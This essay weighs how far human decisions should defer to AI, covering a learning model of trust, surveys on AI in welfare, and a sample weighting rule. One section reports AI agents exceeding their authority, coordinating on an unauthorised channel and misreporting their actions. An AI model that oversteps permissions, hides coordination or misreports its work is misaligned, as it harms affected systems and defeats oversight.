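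1. The doctor and the machine each judge whether a patient needs a biopsy. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, but she has some degree of belief that it is better.
2. When they disagree, she follows the machine if her belief in it is high and her own judgement if it is low.
3. If she orders a biopsy, she sees whether the machine was right and changes her belief. If she doesn't, she leaves her belief as it was.
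4. While her belief is low, she orders biopsies on her own judgement. The machine flagged some of these patients and cleared others, so she sees how good it is at both. If it is the better judge, her belief in it tends to rise.
5. Once her belief is high, she orders biopsies only for patients the machine flagged. She sees its false alarms but not the healthy patients it correctly cleared. If few patients are ill, the false alarms lower her belief until she returns to her own judgement, and the cycle starts again.

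Suppose a doctor doesn't know which of two machines she has. The better one flags 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, while the worse one flags 60 and 20 percent. Each flagged patient who turns out to be ill multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 1.5, because it flags ill patients 1.5 times as often. Each false alarm halves the odds. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, the better machine flags 90 ill and 90 healthy patients. Each pair of one ill and one healthy flagged patient multiplies the odds by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the doctor's confidence falls even though she has the better machine. The 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared would have restored her confidence, but she never learns that they were healthy.

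If illness is common, she can make the opposite mistake. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 patients are ill and she has the worse machine. It flags 300 ill and 100 healthy patients, so there are three correct alarms for each false one, and every such set of four multiplies the odds by 1.5³ × 0.5 = 1.7. Her confidence in the machine rises, and the 200 ill patients it missed do not lower it. She may end up certain that the worse machine is better, or she may correctly reject it, depending partly on the order of the cases.

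These failures occur because the doctor ignores what she could infer from cases she didn't check. In the first example, half of the better machine's alarms are false, but three-quarters of the worse machine's would be. A doctor who knew how common the illness was could use these rates to work out which machine she had. In an appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a decision-maker who uses all the available information, including information from unchecked cases, learns the truth. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many real doctors make this mistake.

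In this model, a person with no prejudice against machines can still keep overriding a better machine, so a high override rate is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. The appendix also covers a prejudiced doctor who gives a machine's errors more weight than its successes. If her prejudice is strong enough, she permanently rejects the better machine but also avoids trusting the worse one.

De Véricourt and Gurkan also show that the doctor learns the truth if she sees the outcome of every case, whether or not she acted. In *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press text about the study, Gurkan recommends learning from machines constantly, "not just selectively". Finding out every outcome would often cost too much, but a hospital could check a random sample of the patients the machine cleared, for example with a follow-up appointment. Sampling is an extension of their result.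 In the example with 100 ill patients, the doctor would have to check about a third of the cleared patients if she counted each check as one case. If she counted each check ten times, because it represents ten patients, a random one in ten would be enough, given enough patients.

### Skill at a task and staying within authority

A record of good results doesn't show whether an AI will stay within its authority. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. A high score in such an evaluation shows only that agents are good at breaking into computers, and more skilled agents can do more damage if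 they exceed their authority.

An agent can also get better at finishing tasks while getting worse at staying within its limits. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, but could continue without asking the user's permission and use outside services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it work past obstacles. A firm that gives agents more authority for every task they complete may therefore give the most authority to an agent that completes tasks by ignoring limits.

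This matters much less for an AI that only supplies a number. A hiring algorithm whose score counts for 60 percent of a decision can be wrong or unfair, but it can't access other systems. For agents that can spend money or change files, a firm can decide how much weight to give an agent's advice separately from what it allows the agent to do. An agent's forecast might count for 80 percent of a purchasing decision while a person still places the order.

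Firms can also keep a record of an agent's conduct, including blocked attempts to exceed its permissions. The rule of three applies here too, so 300 tasks without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of one in a hundred. Good conduct under close supervision may not predict conduct without it. Firms should base this record on their own logs, because an agent may misreport what it did. NDTV Profit reports that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately.

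### Accountability, consent and the right to a human decision

The first premise, that a joint decision should be as accurate as possible, leaves out other things people want from a decision. UK citizens who wanted AI to have less weight than politicians or experts were partly concerned with legitimacy. Someone who loses a welfare benefit may want an official who has to justify the decision and answer for a mistake. She may never have agreed to let an AI judge her. She may also think the state owes her a hearing by another person, as it owes a defendant a trial even when the evidence is overwhelming. These objections don't weaken if the AI's accuracy rises from 90 to 99 percent, so they could justify limiting its weight at any accuracy.

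An AI's success can reduce people's control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a UK survey experiment on the use of AI in tax administration, welfare benefits and bail assessments. Descriptions of efficiency gains from AI raised trust in government but lowered respondents' sense of control. Both fell sharply when the description stressed that people couldn't understand the AI's decisions, couldn't challenge them or couldn't reverse the move to AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains lead a government to rely on AI more and more until it loses the expertise to do without it. A government that gives an AI more weight as its record improves therefore has to keep enough trained staff to be able to reduce that weight later.

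People whose cases an AI judges may also want it to have less weight than other people do. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, surveyed 3,249 people in the US and the UK about AI in welfare decisions. In the first two of their three studies, participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Benefit recipients were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by about 6 points on average in both countries. Non-recipients who guessed recipients' answers overestimated recipients' willingness by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though those in the UK were paid for accurate guesses. If a government set an AI's weight by general opinion, it would probably give the AI more weight than benefit recipients want.

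UK participants slightly preferred a public servant even when the AI was equally fast and accurate, with an average answer of 45.4. They accepted about 5 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week of waiting saved, compared with 2.4 points in the US. Telling UK participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant had no statistically significant effect on their preferences, although Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the study, states that it slightly increased trust.

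But every AI in the surveys wrongly rejected at least as many claims as officials did, so the surveys don't show that people would reject a more accurate one. Accuracy also mattered a great deal to participants. In the third study, about 400 people chose between pairs of AI programs for themselves. Each 1 percent increase in wrongful rejections made them about 1.1 percentage points less likely to choose a program, while each 1 percent cut in waiting time made them only 0.2 points more likely. An AI that made clearly fewer mistakes than officials might have overcome a 5-point preference for humans.

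The objections about accountability and consent are reasons to keep humans responsible, but not to fix the AI's share at 30 percent. A manager can answer for a hiring decision in which an AI has 60 percent of the weight if she chose that weight, can examine the evidence and can change the result. If she keeps 70 percent for herself but approves everything without looking, she is only formally responsible. Someone who thinks no machine should help decide who goes to prison should want its weight to be zero, not 30 percent.

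Human involvement also doesn't guarantee fair treatment. The Max Planck Society describes Smart Check, an Amsterdam program that gave welfare applications a risk score and sent the high-risk ones to staff for a closer look. It disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The city suspended it in 2025. Relying more on the staff's judgment wouldn't necessarily have given applicants an explanation or a way to appeal.

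AI can have a high average weight even if everyone has a right to a human decision, because only some people will use that right. Suppose an AI wrongly rejects 40 of every 1,000 claims and officials wrongly reject 60. If 200 of 1,000 claimants ask for an official, the expected number of wrongful rejections rises from 40 to 44. The AI still decides 80 percent of claims, but nobody has to accept its judgement. This works only if claimants know about the option and don't have to wait much longer for an official.

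### An illustrative rule for one task

In some tasks, accuracy can largely determine how much weight an AI should get. Suppose a hospital predicts how long routine hip replacements will take. A planner and an AI each estimate the length without seeing the other's figure, and the hospital uses a weighted average. It later learns the true length of every operation. The AI can't change the schedule itself, and no patient gives up a right when an estimate changes. The hospital knows from long records that the planner's typical error is 20 minutes.

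The following rule is an illustration, and another hospital could reasonably choose different numbers. The AI starts with 30 percent of the weight. This is the right weight under the best-weight formula if the AI's typical error is about 31 minutes, a deliberately pessimistic assumption. The weight can't rise until the hospital has checked 100 of the AI's estimates.

After every 100 operations, the hospital calculates the AI's typical error so far. To allow for luck, it uses the largest typical error that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence and puts this figure into the formula. If the result is higher than the AI's current weight, the hospital raises the weight towards it by at most 15 points at a time. If the result is lower, the hospital cuts the weight to that level immediately.

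The table shows what happens if the AI's typical error is 14 minutes throughout and its errors are unrelated to the planner's.

| Checked operations | AI's typical error, cautious estimate | Weight this supports | Weight the AI gets | Typical joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 minutes (assumed) | 30% | 30% | 14.6 minutes |
| 100 | 15.9 minutes | 61% | 45% | 12.7 minutes |
| 200 | 15.3 minutes | 63% | 60% | 11.6 minutes |
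| 300 | 15.0 minutes | 64% | 64% | 11.5 minutes |

After 300 operations the weight hardly moves, because even if the hospital knew for certain that the AI's typical error was 14 minutes, that would justify a weight of only 67 percent. Because of the slow start, the joint error during the first 100 operations is 14.6 minutes, slightly worse than if the hospital had used the AI alone, though it could not have known that yet.

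If the AI is wrong by more than 70 minutes, its weight goes back to 30 percent. That is five times its typical error. If the AI's errors followed a bell curve, one this large would occur less than once in a million operations, so it suggests a problem that the average error doesn't capture, such as a wrong procedure code in the data. The weight stays the same if the planner was just as far off, because the cause was then probably a complication during surgery that nobody could have predicted. The hospital can restore the earlier weight once it has found and fixed the cause. If it can't find one, the AI has to build a new record.

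When the supplier changes the model, the count of checked operations goes back to zero and the weight to 30 percent, however well the old version did. If the supplier still offers the old version, the hospital can keep using it at its earned weight while the new version makes estimates that don't count. The hospital can switch once it has checked enough of the new version's estimates to give it a similar weight.
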